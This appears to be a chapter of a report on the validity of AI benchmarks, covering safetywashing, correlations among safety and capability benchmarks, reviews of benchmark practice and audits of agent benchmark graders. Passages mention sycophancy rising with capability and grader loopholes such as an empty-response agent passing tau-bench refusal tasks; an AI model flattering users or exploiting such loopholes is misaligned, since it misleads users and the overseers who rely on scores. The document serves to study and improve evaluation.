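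People also need a reason to try. Someone paid a fixed fee per questionnaire earns more by rushing, so a bonus for correct answers gives a fairer measure of what people can do. If the developers plan to exclude careless participants, they should set the rule before they see the scores. They should also report the time limit and how long people took, because an adult with ten seconds per item will make mistakes on 12 × 8 − 71 that they would not make with a minute.

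The people and the model should get the same items, instructions, tools, number of attempts and grader. A comparison would be misleading if people had pencil and paper while the model could give only the letter of its answer, or if the model had a calculator and people didn't. Some differences are unavoidable because models don't get tired and have read far more than any person.

The same score doesn't justify the same conclusions about a person and a model either. An adult who can solve the baker problem can almost certainly also tell whether 71 is larger than 17, because these skills go together in people. Evaluators have to test whether they go together in a model.

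### Safety benchmarks that track general capability

Researchers can check convergent and discriminant validity for many benchmarks at once by testing a large group of models on all of them. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this to find out whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general capability. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most, to 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and they used it as each model's general capability score.

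Next they correlated general capability with each safety benchmark. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. The correlation, which they write as a percentage, was 82.2% for ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. For comparison, capability benchmarks correlated 67.5% with one another on average. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, had weak negative correlations with capability of around −30% to −40%. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, got worse as models became more capable.

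A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with general capability may still measure something relevant to safety, since better models may really be better at avoiding misconceptions. But a company could raise its "safety" score on such a benchmark just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as safety research.

Ren and colleagues' results for calibration show how much can depend on the metric. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If one model is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, and another is always 95% sure and right 95% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated. But the first has a Brier score of 0.24 and the second about 0.05, where lower is better. The Brier score averages the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what was true, so it mixes calibration with accuracy.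 Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between accuracy and the Brier score, against 20.1% for a metric that measures only the calibration error. Developers who want to measure calibration could therefore end up measuring accuracy if they choose the Brier score, which is the more familiar metric.

### Fifty-six benchmarks and fifty-three models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to the differences between individual concepts. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, using at most 1,000 items from each. Seventeen benchmarks covered capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation), and the other 39 covered seven safety concepts, such as bias, privacy and refusal of harmful requests. Because developers describe what they are measuring inconsistently, Desai and colleagues read each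 team's description and grouped similar ones under one label.

The main analysis excluded eight benchmarks. Four were saturated. On the other four, the rankings of three models differed from an earlier study's, apparently because of formatting. For example, the prompt for bAbI, one of these four, required a one-word answer, but 52 items needed two words, such as "west north" for a route. Forty-seven models scored zero on all 52.

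For the remaining 48 benchmarks, Desai and colleagues compared the order in which each one ranked the models. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which for *n* models without ties is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (*n*³ − *n*)

If two benchmarks rank five models the same way except that the top two swap places, the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120, or 0.9.

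Scores from capability benchmarks with the same label mostly agreed, but scores from safety benchmarks with the same label often did not. The average correlation was 0.29 lower for safety benchmarks than for capability benchmarks, and some pairs labelled refusal, bias or safety detection had correlations near or below zero.

The benchmarks distinguished poorly between capabilities. Except for summarisation, benchmarks with different capability labels agreed just as well as benchmarks with the same label. A model's rank on a reasoning benchmark, for example, predicted its rank on knowledge benchmarks about as well as it predicted its rank on other reasoning benchmarks. Refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) were clearly distinct, with an average correlation of −0.42. A negative correlation is expected, since a model that refuses everything scores perfectly on refusal and fails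 on over-refusal.

Rankings use only one number per model and benchmark, so Desai and colleagues also examined answers to individual items, for the 37 benchmarks where each answer was simply right or wrong. They used item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. In the version they chose, the probability of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the model's ability θ and the item's difficulty *b*:

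P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

An able model will probably get an easy item right, and when θ equals *b* the chance is 50%.

For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this formula in two ways, one giving each AI model a single ability for both benchmarks and the other giving it a separate ability for each. They hid 20% of the answers during fitting and then checked which version predicted them better. Because neither version was fitted to the hidden answers, the two-ability version had no automatic advantage from its extra flexibility. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the formula gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

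| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from using two abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same capability concept, all such pairs | 0.012 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Same safety concept, all such pairs | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

If reasoning and knowledge were distinct abilities, adding a second ability should have helped more for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark than for pairs of reasoning benchmarks, but it helped slightly less. The large gain for refusal and over-refusal is consistent with the rankings, although part of it may come from the method, because a single ability can't describe two scores that move in opposite directions.

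Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks for bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety concepts. This broadly agrees with Ren and colleagues, but the support is weak because the average difference was only 0.04.

### The effect of format

Desai and colleagues estimated how much a shared scoring format and a shared concept each contribute to the correlation between two benchmarks. Campbell and Fiske had raised a similar question about classmates' ratings, asking whether the method matters more than the trait. Desai and colleagues sorted benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal by format: multiple choice, written answers that must match a key, or written answers graded by an LLM judge. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept, so sharing a format was associated with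 about twice as much extra correlation as sharing a concept. When they distinguished only between LLM judges and everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

These numbers probably overstate the effect of format. In this group, every benchmark with an LLM judge measures refusal, and every refusal benchmark except a multiple-choice version of SG-Bench uses an LLM judge, so the effect of format is hard to separate from the effect of the concept measured. Because the analysis has only two formats, reasoning and comprehension benchmarks also count as different concepts with the same format, and any agreement between them adds to the apparent effect of format. The multiple-choice SG-Bench is some evidence that format matters, since its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of other refusal benchmarks, but it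 is only one case.

A comparison among bias benchmarks is more convincing. Several of them score gender and race separately. If they measured gender bias, gender scores from different benchmarks should agree more than gender and race scores from the same benchmark. Instead, the scores from the same benchmark agreed more, by an average of 0.72. Some of the agreement between gender and race scores could be real, since a model with one bias may well have the other, but that would not explain why different tests of gender bias agree so little.

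### A bias benchmark that behaves like a reasoning benchmark

Rankings can also show that a single benchmark is mislabeled. BBQ, a test of social bias, has an item that says Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly.

Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). They tested this because an earlier study with other data had linked BBQ to reasoning. They also concluded that a fairness test from the DecodingTrust collection behaves like a knowledge benchmark, but they got that idea from the same correlations they used to test it, so the result needs confirmation on new models. For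 comparison, they applied the same method to OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, and its original label fitted far better than any capability label.

The BBQ result matters because companies rely on BBQ scores. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ was the only bias benchmark OpenAI used for the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and the only one Anthropic used for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. An improved score in such a release might reflect better reasoning with no change in bias.

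Ren and colleagues had earlier looked at the two halves of BBQ separately. In the ambiguous half, which includes items like the gym example, the text doesn't settle the question. The text does give the answer in the other half, so those items work like ordinary reading questions. The correlation with general capability was −37.3% for the ambiguous half and 76.8% for the other. Desai and colleagues averaged accuracy over both halves, so much of the link with reasoning may come from the reading questions. Companies could preserve more information by reporting the two halves separately.

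Desai and colleagues split the models at October 2024 and repeated the analysis in each group. Eight of the nine main results held in both, and the gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was larger among the newer models. Changing the default LLM judge made little difference. Still, many of the 53 models are small, and none is among the strongest of late 2026.

### What correlations can't settle

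Cronbach and Meehl note that when two benchmarks with the same label disagree, there is no way to tell whether the fault lies with the first benchmark, the second or the concept. In the study by Desai and colleagues, one benchmark labelled "privacy" checks whether a model reveals people's email addresses, while another compares a model's ratings of how sensitive some information is with people's ratings. A model could easily do well on one and badly on the other even if both benchmarks are sound.

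Some useful concepts are collections of different things. Doctors assess newborns with the Apgar score, which adds up five signs, and a low correlation between the signs is no reason to abandon it. Desai and colleagues accept that many safety concepts may be like this, and they don't take weak agreement between benchmarks as proof that the benchmarks are bad. Separate scores for the parts are especially important for such concepts, and one privacy benchmark should not substitute for another.

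Strong agreement is also ambiguous, because a third factor can produce it. Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Model size can likewise make scores on different tests rise together. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied results from a public leaderboard and found that the standard methods for extracting abilities from scores mostly recovered how large each model was. The models that Desai and colleagues tested also vary widely in size, from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

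A little arithmetic shows how far this could go. Suppose a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark each correlate 0.8 with general ability. That alone would make them correlate 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, with each other. If the observed correlation is 0.70, the standard formula for removing the influence of general ability gives

(0.70 − 0.64) ÷ (1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.17

So the two benchmarks would have little in common beyond general ability, despite their strong correlation. Desai and colleagues did not make this adjustment but suggest it for future work. Until someone does, their capability results show that these benchmarks don't separate reasoning from knowledge across a very mixed group of models. They don't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability, or that a laboratory couldn't improve one without the other.

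Kearns built a statistical model that allows an AI model's size to influence its abilities and its abilities to influence its scores, and that accounts for measurement error. It fitted the leaderboard data better than the usual approach from psychology, and the dominant factor that had stood in for size disappeared. Kearns also hopes that combining many imperfect benchmarks will average out their faults. This works for independent mistakes, such as wrong answer keys in different places, but not for a fault that all the benchmarks share, such as a multiple-choice format.

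### Whether prediction is enough

Showing that a score measures a capability would be unnecessary if a benchmark only had to predict useful outcomes. Some psychologists thought their own tests only needed to predict outcomes. Cronbach and Meehl quote Anastasi, who dismissed as "pure speculation" any claim that a test measures more than the outcome it predicts. Spiker and McCandless wanted to replace validation with a record of how strongly each test predicts other variables of interest.

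A company that runs a help desk has good reason to take this view, because it wants the model that solves the most customers' problems. If a crossword benchmark identified that model most reliably, the company would have no reason to care whether crosswords measure reasoning. It can count solved problems, whereas people have argued for decades about what reasoning is. Messick accepts part of this argument. Difficult wording is a fault in a science test if the score is meant to show knowledge of science, but it does no harm if the only aim is to predict success in a job that requires reading as well as science.

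Cronbach and Meehl reply that people who use tests usually have to make predictions about new situations. A counsellor must judge how a client will cope with something that no study has covered, and can do so only by using a general idea such as anxiety. The same is true of a new AI model, which people will soon use for thousands of jobs that nobody has tested it on. A law firm learns nothing from the crossword result unless someone can explain why crosswords predicted success at the help desk.

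Training can also stop a test from predicting an outcome. Cronbach and Meehl write that if coaching raises a pupil's test score but not the pupil's schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of ability. If coaching raises both, the test still measures something useful. Once AI companies start training their models on crosswords, crossword scores could stop predicting how well a model does at the help desk, and the company running the help desk would find out only from its customers.

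The outcome used to check a benchmark may itself be a poor measure. A help desk's count of closed cases, for example, includes those of customers who gave up. Cronbach and Meehl compare this problem to the history of the thermometer. People first trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of touch. They came to trust it over touch because it gave more regular results and fitted a theory of heat. They could not have discovered this if they had treated touch as the final standard.

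Some evidence suggests that modelling constructs and predicting outcomes can support each other. Kearns's statistical model, based on underlying abilities, predicted scores on new benchmarks better than an existing method designed for prediction. But this result comes from one dataset, and the outcomes were scores on other benchmarks rather than performance on real work.

A company that uses models for one stable task, such as answering help desk requests, doesn't need a theory of reasoning as long as it regularly measures how well they do that task. But a developer who announces that a model is good at reasoning is making a claim about tasks nobody has tried it on yet. Results from one help desk can't support that claim, and neither can a high score on one reasoning benchmark.

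## What reviews of published benchmarks found

Evaluators and psychologists have given benchmark developers plenty of advice. Since 2024, several research teams have checked published benchmarks against a list of good practices and counted how many developers follow them.

### BetterBench's 46 criteria

*BetterBench*, which introduced the five-stage life cycle, was an early attempt. Reuel and colleagues interviewed more than 20 people, including policymakers, AI researchers, model users, and developers of models and benchmarks. They also read about benchmarking in other fields, from transistors to bioinformatics. They kept only the practices that a benchmark developer controls, that an outsider can check, and that they and the interviewees agreed on. This left 46 criteria: 14 for design, 10 for implementation, 19 for documentation and 3 for maintenance. These rules excluded some important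 questions, such as how easily a model's developers could raise its score without improving the underlying ability. There are no criteria for retirement, because nobody can judge how well developers will retire a benchmark that people still use.

Each benchmark gets 0, 5, 10 or 15 points on each criterion. On human performance, for example, it gets 0 if its developers don't mention the subject, 5 if they mention it in passing, 10 if they give a human score, and 15 if they also explain how they obtained that score. At least two of the researchers scored each benchmark independently and then agreed on a final score. They considered an average of 10 reasonably good.

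The review scored 24 benchmarks. Sixteen were for foundation models (large general-purpose models, such as language models), and eight were for other systems, such as game-playing programs.

| Benchmarks | Design | Implementation | Documentation | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 10.8 | 6.2 | 10.1 | 9.6 |
| For foundation models | 10.6 | 5.5 | 10.3 | 9.1 |
| For other systems | 11.2 | 7.5 | 9.9 | 10.6 |

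Implementation was the weakest stage. Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for replicating the original paper's results, and another four had a script that covered only some of them. For 14 benchmarks, the developers neither ran a model more than once nor reported any uncertainty. Only three had a build status, an automatic check that shows whether the latest version of the code still runs.

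MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had the lowest overall score, 5.5. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scored 11.0. Anthropic had reported results on both when it released Claude 3, without mentioning any difference in quality. Reuel and colleagues did not assess construct validity, which they thought would require experts in each field, so their scores don't show how well either benchmark measures the knowledge it is meant to test.

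*BetterBench* took several of its criteria, including baselines for human performance and random guessing, from the essay by Hendrycks and Woodside. It is good evidence of how many developers follow such advice, but it therefore adds little independent support for the advice itself.

Reuel and colleagues planned to keep adding results to BetterBench, an online database that rates benchmarks with up to three stars, with an explanation of the score for each criterion. In September 2026, the home page still described 24 benchmarks and advertised a chance to meet the team at a December 2024 conference. The team may have added benchmarks without updating the home page, but anyone who uses a rating should check how old it is.

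### Documentation and maintenance

The 19 documentation criteria fall into five groups.

| Subject | What developers should provide | Why users need it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A list of required software with version numbers, a quick-start guide, comments in the code, and an overview of the files and functions | To run the benchmark without guesswork |
| Reasons | The rationale for each type of task, the decisions and trade-offs made along the way, any cultural assumptions, and the limitations | To judge whether the benchmark suits their purpose |
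| Data | The sources, cleaning, labelling and representativeness of the data, in a standard format with machine-readable metadata and a permanent identifier | To spot biases, and to find the data years later |
| Scores | The exact formula for each metric, and the statistical significance or uncertainty of the results | To tell a real difference from noise |
| Status | A licence and acceptance by a peer-reviewed venue | To know whether they may use the benchmark and whether outsiders have examined it |

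Developers get full points for limitations only if they cover both the use of the benchmark and its design. The developers of the baker benchmark would get 10 points for warning that a high score doesn't show that a model can do bookkeeping. To get the full 15, they would also have to say that all the benchmark's numbers are under a hundred.

Some of this work can be automated. *Auto-BenchmarkCard* (Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that collects information about a benchmark from papers and online repositories, drafts a description and checks its factual accuracy. This is useful when the facts are scattered across several places, but the tool cannot recover information the developers never recorded, such as why they chose word problems over plain sums.

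To maintain a benchmark, developers should check at least once a year that its code still works, respond to reported problems within three months, and name a contact person. The yearly check is necessary because benchmarks depend on other people's software, which changes. Reuel and colleagues admit that both time limits are somewhat arbitrary.

In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined 31 safety benchmarks on jailbreaks, hallucination (when a model makes things up) and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model). Two doctoral researchers tried to run the code for each benchmark, with up to four hours for setup and debugging. Only 39% worked without modification, and only 16% had flawless installation instructions. One common cause of failure was that developers hadn't specified which version of OpenAI's software package their code needed. The code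 broke when OpenAI released version 1.0, and each user had to find their own fix. Different fixes can lead to different scores, so the scores two papers report on the same benchmark may not be comparable.

This is stronger evidence than a documentation score because Chu and colleagues ran the code. It also supports the low implementation scores in *BetterBench*, but only for safety benchmarks.

### What 445 papers report

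Bean and colleagues reviewed far more benchmarks than Reuel and colleagues did, and concentrated on construct validity. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with the language model GPT-4o mini left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read the remaining papers and kept 445.

To check the screening, the team classified 50 papers by hand and found that the model had wrongly excluded one of the nine relevant papers. At that rate, the review would have missed about 55 benchmarks, though nine papers are too few for a good estimate. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it provides little evidence about industry practice.

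| What the reviewers found in a paper | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A definition of the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Some evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Random sampling of at least some items | 17.1% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that other researchers use the same word differently. "Harmlessness" is a typical case. Together, the two figures imply that only about 41% of the papers had a widely accepted definition.

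*EvalSafetyGap* points out that the 16.0% figure doesn't mean the other differences between models are noise. If one model gets 90% on a thousand questions and another gets 50%, the first clearly did better, even without a statistical test.

Direct evidence of external validity was also very rare in the papers Bean and colleagues reviewed. They report that 31.2% of papers compared their results with a more realistic setting, but most of these qualified because the reviewers considered the benchmark itself realistic. Only 23 made an actual comparison, such as checking exam results against how well a model helps doctors in practice.

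The reviewers judged that 435 papers made claims consistent with the scope of their own definitions and 18 did not, so in their judgement exaggerated claims were not the main problem.

### How far the reviewers agreed

Most of these judgements came from one reviewer per paper. To test their consistency, Bean and colleagues had a second person review 46 of the papers. They measured agreement with the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which corrects for guessing:

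(observed agreement − 1/*k*) ÷ (1 − 1/*k*)

Here *k* is the number of possible answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the reviewers agreed no more often than if both had picked answers at random. The average over 30 questions was 0.524, which Bean and colleagues call moderate.

Agreement on individual questions varied widely around the average. The two reviewers agreed fairly well on whether a paper gave a human baseline (kappa 0.610), but much less on its sampling method (0.122) or whether it defined its phenomenon (0.073). On that last question they agreed on just 53.7% of papers, whereas two people who each said "yes" to a random 78% of papers would agree about 66% of the time.

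The claim that 78.2% of papers define their phenomenon is therefore shaky. Bean, Hafner and colleagues wrote in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, an essay for a general audience, that about half of the papers lacked a clear definition. A strict reviewer and a lenient one could easily reach such different totals. Bean and colleagues do not report reviewer agreement on the question about uncertainty, but reviewers should find it easier to spot an error bar than to decide what counts as a definition.

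A high agreement rate can also be misleading. The reviewers agreed 92.7% of the time on whether claims matched definitions, but almost every answer was "yes". Two people who each said "yes" to a random 96% of papers would agree about as often.

### Eight recommendations, applied to GSM8K

Bean and colleagues drew eight recommendations from their review and applied them to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. One academic who reviewed the study called the recommendations "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper", adapted to AI. That description is fair, and it makes the low share of benchmarks that follow these practices more striking.

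Developers should first define the phenomenon they want to measure, so that users don't interpret the score differently. The definition should say what is excluded, and any parts of the phenomenon should be scored separately. If there is no agreed definition, it helps to state what the phenomenon is not, for instance that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. GSM8K's developers do this fairly well. They describe problems that use basic arithmetic and probe informal reasoning, and say the difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logic. Bean and colleagues would also label each problem with how much of each skill it requires.

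The second recommendation is to measure only that phenomenon. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a structured format such as JSON, and a model that gets the format wrong can fail even if its answer is right. Developers can test such side skills separately, allow retries, and check that the software extracts answers correctly. In GSM8K, the side skill is calculation. The developers gave their own model a calculator, but other testers might not. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with an expression and having the scoring program calculate the result. For the baker question, a model could answer "12 × 8 − 71".

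The items should also represent the whole task. In 12.3% of papers, developers chose all their data because it was easy to get, and in another 27.0% they chose some of it that way. It is better to define the range of possible items first, then sample at random or from each part of that range. Bean and colleagues argue that a small set chosen this way can be more valid than a large one and cheaper to run. They also want developers to check the quality of the items and include reworded versions, because small changes that people hardly notice can cause models to make mistakes. GSM8K's developers gave their question writers varied starting prompts and had people test the resulting questions, but they didn't include reworded versions.

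Taking items from existing benchmarks, as 42.6% of papers do, can carry old faults into a new test. Developers who reuse data should acknowledge its limitations, explain what they changed, and compare scores on the old and new versions. They should also check material from human exams. *BenchMarker* (2026) examined 39 papers that introduced multiple-choice benchmarks and found that 23% reported no quality control. Exam questions had flaws too, although some of the developers had assumed that such questions must be good. This recommendation doesn't apply to GSM8K, whose developers wrote everything from scratch.

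The fifth recommendation is to prepare for contamination by keeping a held-out set and adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps AI companies find the benchmark in their training data and remove it. Bean and colleagues recommend both for GSM8K. Models did markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, so contamination had probably raised their GSM8K scores.

Next, developers should use statistics to compare models. They should justify the number of items, report the uncertainty of every main score, and describe any human raters, since a different group might have given different ratings. GSM8K does this well because it has many items and its developers reported standard deviations over several runs.

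In an error analysis, developers sort models' wrong answers into types and check whether the failures come from lacking the ability they meant to measure. If half the errors on the baker benchmark came from misreading the stories, its developers would need to simplify the wording or stop calling it an arithmetic test. GSM8K was published without an error analysis, but other researchers later classified the errors and used the results to improve models.

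Finally, developers should justify the benchmark's construct validity by explaining each step from the definition to the tasks, items, metric and claims, and by discussing the trade-offs. Multiple-choice questions, for instance, are easy to score but rarely resemble real use. GSM8K's developers explained how it improved on earlier sets of maths problems, but Bean and colleagues wanted more explanation of how such problems relate to logical reasoning in general. They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of grade-school maths, but that problems arise when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning.

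### Equal weights and easy points

Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K without re-solving its problems. Reviewers who read only a benchmark's paper will rarely notice errors in its answer key. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated system to check 34,285 tasks and flagged major issues in about a quarter of them.

Scoring makes this limitation worse, because a single number doesn't show what the reviewers did not check. Reuel and colleagues weight every criterion equally, but acknowledge that some matter more or take more effort than others. Suppose the developers of the baker benchmark spend an afternoon adding a software list, a quick-start guide, code comments and a licence that it lacked. Their usability score averages the 32 criteria for implementation, documentation and maintenance, so it rises by 4 × 15 ÷ 32, or about 1.9 points.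 Running every model five times and reporting the uncertainty would add only about 0.5 points, and restoring the missing "each" would add none.

*An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (2025) has the same weakness. It gives a benchmark one point for each statement that is true of it, so having an academic paper counts as much as clearly explaining how the benchmark is scored.

Some criteria are also poor measures of what they are meant to assess. *BetterBench* gives a benchmark full points for responding to users if it has no open problem reports, but Reuel and colleagues note that it may have none because hardly anyone uses it. Developers could also change the date of their last code check without checking anything. The checklist's terms of use forbid this, but a reviewer would have trouble detecting it.

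*BetterBench* responds to the gaming problem by arguing that a developer who meets only the easy criteria still produces a better benchmark than one who meets none. This is true, but it doesn't solve the problem, because Reuel and colleagues also want people to use the scores to choose between benchmarks. They suggest that regulators could accept only benchmarks above a certain score. A poor benchmark with thorough documentation could then score higher than a better one. The paper also suggests that regulators could require particular criteria, which would be safer, because a good licence could not make up for missing uncertainty estimates.

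Developers can find it hard to fill in a checklist honestly. When Reuel and colleagues assessed *BetterBench* itself as an example, they answered "yes" for a build status, a software list and contact details because they intended to add them on publication. Under their own scoring rules, a software list that developers mention but don't provide earns 5 points out of 15.

Bean and colleagues avoid some of these problems by not giving a score. They ask developers to publish the completed checklist as an appendix and explain every item they skipped. If developers left out confidence intervals because repeated runs cost too much, for example, readers can see that and decide whether the omission matters.

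Benchmarks can also be ranked by measured results, so that empty paperwork doesn't help them. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) does this with numerical indicators, including how well a benchmark separates models and how many times it has been used. But these indicators have their own biases. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, came first with 56 recorded uses. SWE-Lancer, which tests freelance programming work, separated models better but came second, with only three uses.

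Popularity is a doubtful sign of a benchmark's quality. Chu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks were cited more when their authors were prominent and when the code ran without changes, but they found no link between citations and code quality. Developers therefore have more reason to make a benchmark run on the first try than to make its code easy to maintain.

### How common a practice is and how much it helps

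Reviews like these show how common a practice is, but not how much it improves measurement. Knowing that 16.0% of papers estimate uncertainty, for example, is not enough to work out how many conclusions would change if the rest did too. To measure the improvement, researchers would have to compare benchmarks that follow the practice with ones that don't, using an outcome such as how well their scores predict performance on real work.

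Comparing existing benchmarks is unlikely to show which practices make a benchmark better at predicting real work. In *BetterBench*, design and usability scores had a correlation of 0.69, probably because teams that are careful about one aspect of a benchmark tend to be careful about the others. If benchmarks with error analyses turned out to predict real work better, the reason might be the domain experts, the larger budget or the extra year of work. A better test would change one thing at a time in a single benchmark, for example by scoring the same models before and after developers simplify the answer format.

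### Whether practice has improved

Neither review seems to have been repeated directly, so the evidence for change since 2024 is indirect. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) sampled papers from 2024 to 2026 that use an LLM judge to compare systems. About 46% of the eligible papers reported uncertainty, and about 20% reported replication. The 46% is much higher than the 16.0% that Bean and colleagues found, but many of the newer papers use existing benchmarks instead of introducing them. The 2026 study also used a language model to code the papers, and the model agreed with human checks about 88% of the time.

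The evidence on safety benchmarks is less encouraging. Chu and colleagues found no significant improvement between November 2022 and November 2024, but that period ended before developers could have responded to *BetterBench*. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks and concluded that the field still had no lasting norms for maintaining them.

A much larger study, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), provides evidence about checklists in general. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. From this they estimate that the share of reproducible papers grew from 28% to 64%. That estimate is much less certain than the rise in open code and data, because it relies on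 an earlier project that reproduced 6 of 7 papers with open code and data, and 5 of 15 with open data alone.

Most of the improvement began before the conferences introduced checklists for authors. Code sharing grew by 4.2 percentage points a year before 2019, when NeurIPS became the first of the five conferences to adopt a checklist, and by 5.8 points a year afterwards. Use of open datasets grew more slowly after 2019 than before, although it had less room to rise. Coakley and colleagues conclude that the change is probably due more to a broad movement towards open science than to the checklists.

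The main exception is hardware. At NeurIPS, the share of papers that described the computers used for their experiments grew by 0.8 percentage points a year before the checklist and 11.7 points a year after it. Coakley and colleagues can't rule out other causes, since authors choose where to submit their work. But the checklist may well have caused the faster growth, because authors can describe their hardware in a sentence without running new experiments. Bean and colleagues want conference reviewers to ask for uncertainty estimates with every new benchmark. A similar jump is less likely there, because authors would often have to pay for extra runs.

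## What audits of tasks and graders found

Auditors examine a benchmark's tasks, run its graders and read models' submissions to find faults not described in its paper. Several teams have audited benchmarks that AI companies cite in their model releases, including some that experts had already screened for errors.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues, who introduced the terms task validity and outcome validity, wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for people who build or use agent benchmarks. They based it on a study of 17 popular agent benchmarks, faults that other researchers had reported, software testing methods, and their own experience building benchmarks. The checklist has 43 checks in three groups.

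Ten checks cover task validity. An agent's task comes with tools and a simulated environment, and a fault in either can make the task impossible or open a shortcut. Builders should tell the agent which software versions it has, and stop the run if an outside service fails. They should clear leftovers from earlier tasks, keep the agent away from the answers, and freeze the environment when they release the benchmark. They should also verify the answer key, provide a program that solves each task automatically, and investigate odd results in trial runs, because an easy task that agents always fail may be impossible, and success on only the hard tasks may mean there is a shortcut.

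Another 20 checks cover outcome validity, because each way of grading an agent's work has its own weaknesses.

| How the benchmark grades | What can go wrong | What builders should do |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the whole response with a key | "Twenty-five" fails when the key is "25" | Allow equivalent answers and extra words, or state the required format |
| Searches the response for the answer | "Not 25" passes, and so does a list of every possible answer | Handle negation and lists, and choose answers that are hard to guess |
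| Uses an LLM judge | The judge makes mistakes, contradicts itself or falls for tricks | Measure its accuracy, consistency and agreement with people |
| Runs unit tests, which check single parts of a program | The tests miss unusual cases or reject valid code | Have people check the tests, and measure how much of the code they run |
| Runs fuzz tests, which compare a program with a trusted one on random inputs | The inputs are too similar to expose errors | Vary the type, size and layout of the inputs, and include extreme cases |
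| Runs end-to-end tests, which imitate a user's whole visit | The tests skip some steps, or the same code passes one day and fails the next | Cover every path a user can take, and remove randomness |
| Compares the final state of a database or website with the correct one | An agent passes by doing nothing, or does damage elsewhere unnoticed | List every acceptable end state, and check parts that should not change |
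| Calculates a quality score | An agent raises the score without doing the task | Choose a measure that is hard to exploit |

The other 13 checks are about reporting. Builders can't remove every fault, especially if they grade with tests or an LLM judge, so readers need to know how much the remaining faults matter. Zhu and colleagues want builders to publish the data and code, name the ability they are testing, report baselines and uncertainty, and quantify how much known faults distort the scores. A team that can't check every item can estimate the error rate from a sample.

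### What the checklist turned up in ten benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and none met every reporting criterion. They also ran experiments to measure how much the faults changed the scores, which is more informative for users than a count of unmet criteria.

The simplest example comes from τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The grader checks only that the booking data hasn't changed. An agent that returns an empty response therefore passes all of these tasks and scores 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. The total score alone doesn't show how many bookings the GPT-4o agent handled. The fault matters much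 less in the shop tasks, where only 6% of requests are impossible.

KernelBench tests how well AI systems write fast programs for graphics chips by comparing each program's output with a trusted program's on random inputs. The numbers in the inputs varied, but their shape and memory layout did not, so programs that would fail on other layouts passed. Zhu and colleagues re-examined a published set of these programs and found that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points. Faults can also lower scores. In OSWorld, which tests how well agents use a computer, 13 of the 46 tasks for the Chrome browser had broken because websites changed, which understated one leading agent's score on those tasks by 28 points.

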